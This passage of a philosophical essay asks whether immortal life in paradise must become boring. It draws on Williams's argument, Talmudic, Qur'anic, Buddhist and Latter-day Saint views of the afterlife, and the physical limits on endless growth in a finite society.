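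The paper's own solution begins with a gap in Williams's argument that immortals would run out of desires that gave them a reason to live. Having such a desire may be enough to make someone want to live, but it doesn't follow that someone without one will want to die. Williams and most of his critics assume that boredom is our natural state and that we return to it unless something keeps us interested. The paper compares this to Aristotle's belief that moving objects stop unless something keeps pushing them. In Newton's physics, they keep going unless something stops them, and contentment might work the same way. People in the state the paper calls serenity, who want only to continue as they are, couldn't become bored.

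People today do often get bored in the way Williams assumed. Geana's participants became more bored as they realised that a game had nothing to teach them. But the claim about serenity concerns people who no longer want anything else, and it is close to true by definition. The harder question is whether serenity is good for them. Ed Boyden's video watchers might also want only to continue as they were. The paper can say that serene people in heaven are with God, but then being with God is what makes their life good, and serenity only explains why they don't leave it.

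### No rest for scholars

The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, contains a saying that scholars have no rest in this world or the world to come (Berakhot 64a). The saying is supported by a psalm about people who go "from strength to strength" until they appear before God. It follows praise for someone who goes straight from the synagogue to the study hall, so the movement is from one religious effort to another, and having no rest is part of the reward.

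The saying comes from Rav, a third-century rabbi in Babylonia. The same tractate also attributes to him a very different picture of the world to come, in which there is no eating, drinking, business, jealousy or rivalry, and the righteous sit with crowns on their heads and enjoy the radiance of God's presence (Berakhot 17a). The medieval philosopher Maimonides took the crowns to be the knowledge that the righteous had gained during their lives, so on his reading they enjoy in the next world what they had already learned. The Talmud doesn't reconcile the two sayings, though people could presumably enjoy God's presence by studying.

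In another story, the scholars of the heavenly academy are debating a difficult case about skin disease and ritual purity (Bava Metzia 86a). God says the person is pure and everyone else says impure, so they agree to ask Rabbah bar Nahmani, a human expert who is still alive. He dies declaring the person pure. In this story, being close to God doesn't settle every question at once, since the scholars disagree with him and value the argument enough to send for another participant.

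The rabbis also saw a limit to what people could do after death. According to a saying in the Mishnah, the older core of the Talmud, one hour of repentance and good deeds in this world is better than the whole life of the world to come, and one hour of bliss there is better than the whole life of this world (Avot 4:17). This suggests that people can't improve morally in paradise as they can here, even if they can go on learning.

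### Gardens that nobody wants to leave

The Qur'an says that believers who do good will live for ever in the gardens of paradise and will not want to move anywhere else (18:107–108). The fourteenth-century commentator Ibn Kathir explained that this rules out the boredom people might expect from staying in one place for ever. The next verse says that if the sea were ink for writing God's words, it would run out before the words did, though the Qur'an doesn't present this as the reason believers never want to leave.

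People in the Islamic paradise don't want to leave, but their lives there still change. In a well-known hadith (a report of something Muhammad said), they go to a market every Friday, where a north wind blows on their faces and clothes and they become more beautiful. They return home to find that their families have become more beautiful too. The Qur'an also says that people in paradise will have whatever they wish for, "and with Us is more" (50:35). Many commentators took "more" to mean seeing God. In another verse, people who receive fruit say they have had it before, but it only resembles the earlier fruit (2:25). Commentators often explained that it looks the same but tastes different.

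Abu al-Hudhayl, a theologian who taught in Basra and Baghdad in the eighth and ninth centuries, thought this activity would stop. He reasoned that a series of movements with a beginning must also have an end, so the people of paradise would eventually come to a permanent rest, with every pleasure gathered together in them. Opponents asked what would happen to someone who was just reaching for a piece of fruit when the movements stopped. Most Muslim theologians rejected his conclusion, and his principle is false of the counting numbers, which have a first member but no last one. His paradise is nevertheless an unusually pure example of a static state, reached by people who had lived varied lives until then.

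### Heavens that end

Buddhist texts describe many heavens, and life in each of them ends. In the heaven of the Thirty-Three, one day lasts a hundred human years, and the gods live for a thousand years of such days, or 36 million human years. Gods in some other heavens live far longer. When the effects of the good deeds that led to rebirth there run out, the god dies and is reborn somewhere else, possibly somewhere much worse. One early text lists the signs that a god is about to die: their garlands wither, their clothes get dirty, their armpits sweat, their body loses its glow, and they no longer enjoy their heavenly seat.

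In Buddhist reasoning, anything produced by causes lasts only as long as those causes do. Good deeds produce life in heaven, and no finite number of them can sustain it for ever. A longer or more varied heaven would also end. The god who stops enjoying the seat has something like Origen's satiety, but Buddhism attributes this to changed conditions, not to the god having seen everything.

Nirvana is different because, according to Buddhist texts, nothing produces it, so it has no causes that could run out. The texts describe it as unborn, unconditioned and the end of craving. When someone asked the Buddha where an awakened person goes after death, he asked in return which direction a fire goes when it has burned up its fuel, a question that has no answer. Sariputta, one of his leading disciples, called nirvana happiness. When another monk asked how it could be happiness if nothing is felt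 there, Sariputta answered that it is happiness because nothing is felt there.

Nirvana can't be boring, because boredom requires wanting something else and nirvana ends wanting. Buddhist texts generally don't describe nirvana as a place or a period of time, so it can't be static in the way a society can. They don't describe it as union with a god either, which distinguishes it from a similar-sounding view that Kant ridiculed. *Moral Mysticism in Kant's Religion of Practical Reason* (2023) quotes his attack on the "monstrous system" he attributed to the Chinese philosopher Laozi, in which people reach the highest good by dissolving into God.

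Mahayana Buddhists also honour bodhisattvas, who work to free all other beings from suffering. Some Mahayana texts say that a fully awakened Buddha settles neither in the cycle of rebirth nor in a nirvana that leaves others behind. In these texts, such a being has no cravings but never stops acting, though its activity depends on others needing help.

### Becoming like God

Joseph Smith, who founded the Latter-day Saint movement, said in an 1844 sermon that God had once been a man and that people could become gods themselves by going from one small degree to another. Latter-day Saints call this eternal progression. On this account, people in heaven grow because God became what he is by growing. Smith also taught that God did not create minds from nothing, and that people take what they have learned into the next life.

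The movement's leaders soon disagreed about whether God is still learning. Brigham Young, Smith's successor in Utah, preached that God and his children progress eternally. The apostle Orson Pratt argued that God already knows everything, and Young publicly condemned some of his writings. More than a century later, another apostle, Bruce McConkie, took a position closer to Pratt's. He called it a heresy to say that God is progressing in knowledge, because people couldn't fully trust a God who might discover something new tomorrow. McConkie thought God progresses because his kingdoms and his family keep growing. Eugene England, a Latter-day Saint essayist, tried to keep both views by suggesting that God is perfect in relation to our world while continuing to progress in a higher one.

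People who hope to become like God will always have something to learn if Young is right. If McConkie is right, they will eventually know everything, and after that only their works and their descendants will increase. Someone who values discovery might find this static, because the growth is only in quantity, but McConkie could reply that each new child is a different person to love.

Latter-day Saints also disagree about whether people can move up from one to another of the three "kingdoms of glory" to which God assigns them after judgement. Some leaders have considered it possible, and others, including McConkie, have denied it. If people can't move up, those in a lower kingdom might improve for ever and still never reach what those in the highest kingdom had at the start, just as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... always increases without reaching 1.

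### Could these answers work in a finite society?

Gregory, Leibniz and Edwards all describe a paradise in which people have something they can never finish exploring. Mathematics could give a finite society an endless supply of truths, but no guarantee that the remaining ones were worth knowing. In Christian belief, God solves that problem because his goodness is as unlimited as his being. *In Defence of Inactivity* disputes whether this makes God endlessly interesting, but without God, the endless supply and its value have to come from separate sources.

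Endless personal growth also needs unlimited memory. Edwards's saints keep all their old ideas, but people made of matter could do this only until they ran out of storage. Sandberg and Manheim's limit for the Milky Way is about 10^134 bits, or 10^124 bits for each of ten billion people. Someone who added a billion bits a second could continue for about 3 × 10^107 years if storage were the only constraint. Physical limits therefore allow extremely long growth at a steady rate, but not the endless growth that Edwards and the Latter-day Saints describe.

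A society couldn't have a timeless vision, since people living together act one after another. But nirvana and serenity prevent boredom by changing what people want, and neither requires God to be infinite. A society that could redesign its members' minds might produce something like serenity, which would require no new discoveries or resources beyond those needed to keep everyone alive. It could also copy the Friday market by giving people pleasures that regain their appeal between visits, although it couldn't make people more beautiful every week for ever if beauty has a limit.

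Serenity would be riskier for an engineered paradise than for the blessed in Aquinas's heaven. Aquinas held that the blessed can't be wrong about having reached the best thing, because the vision of God rules out false judgements. People in an engineered paradise would have only their own calculations to rely on, and once they were serene they wouldn't want to check them.
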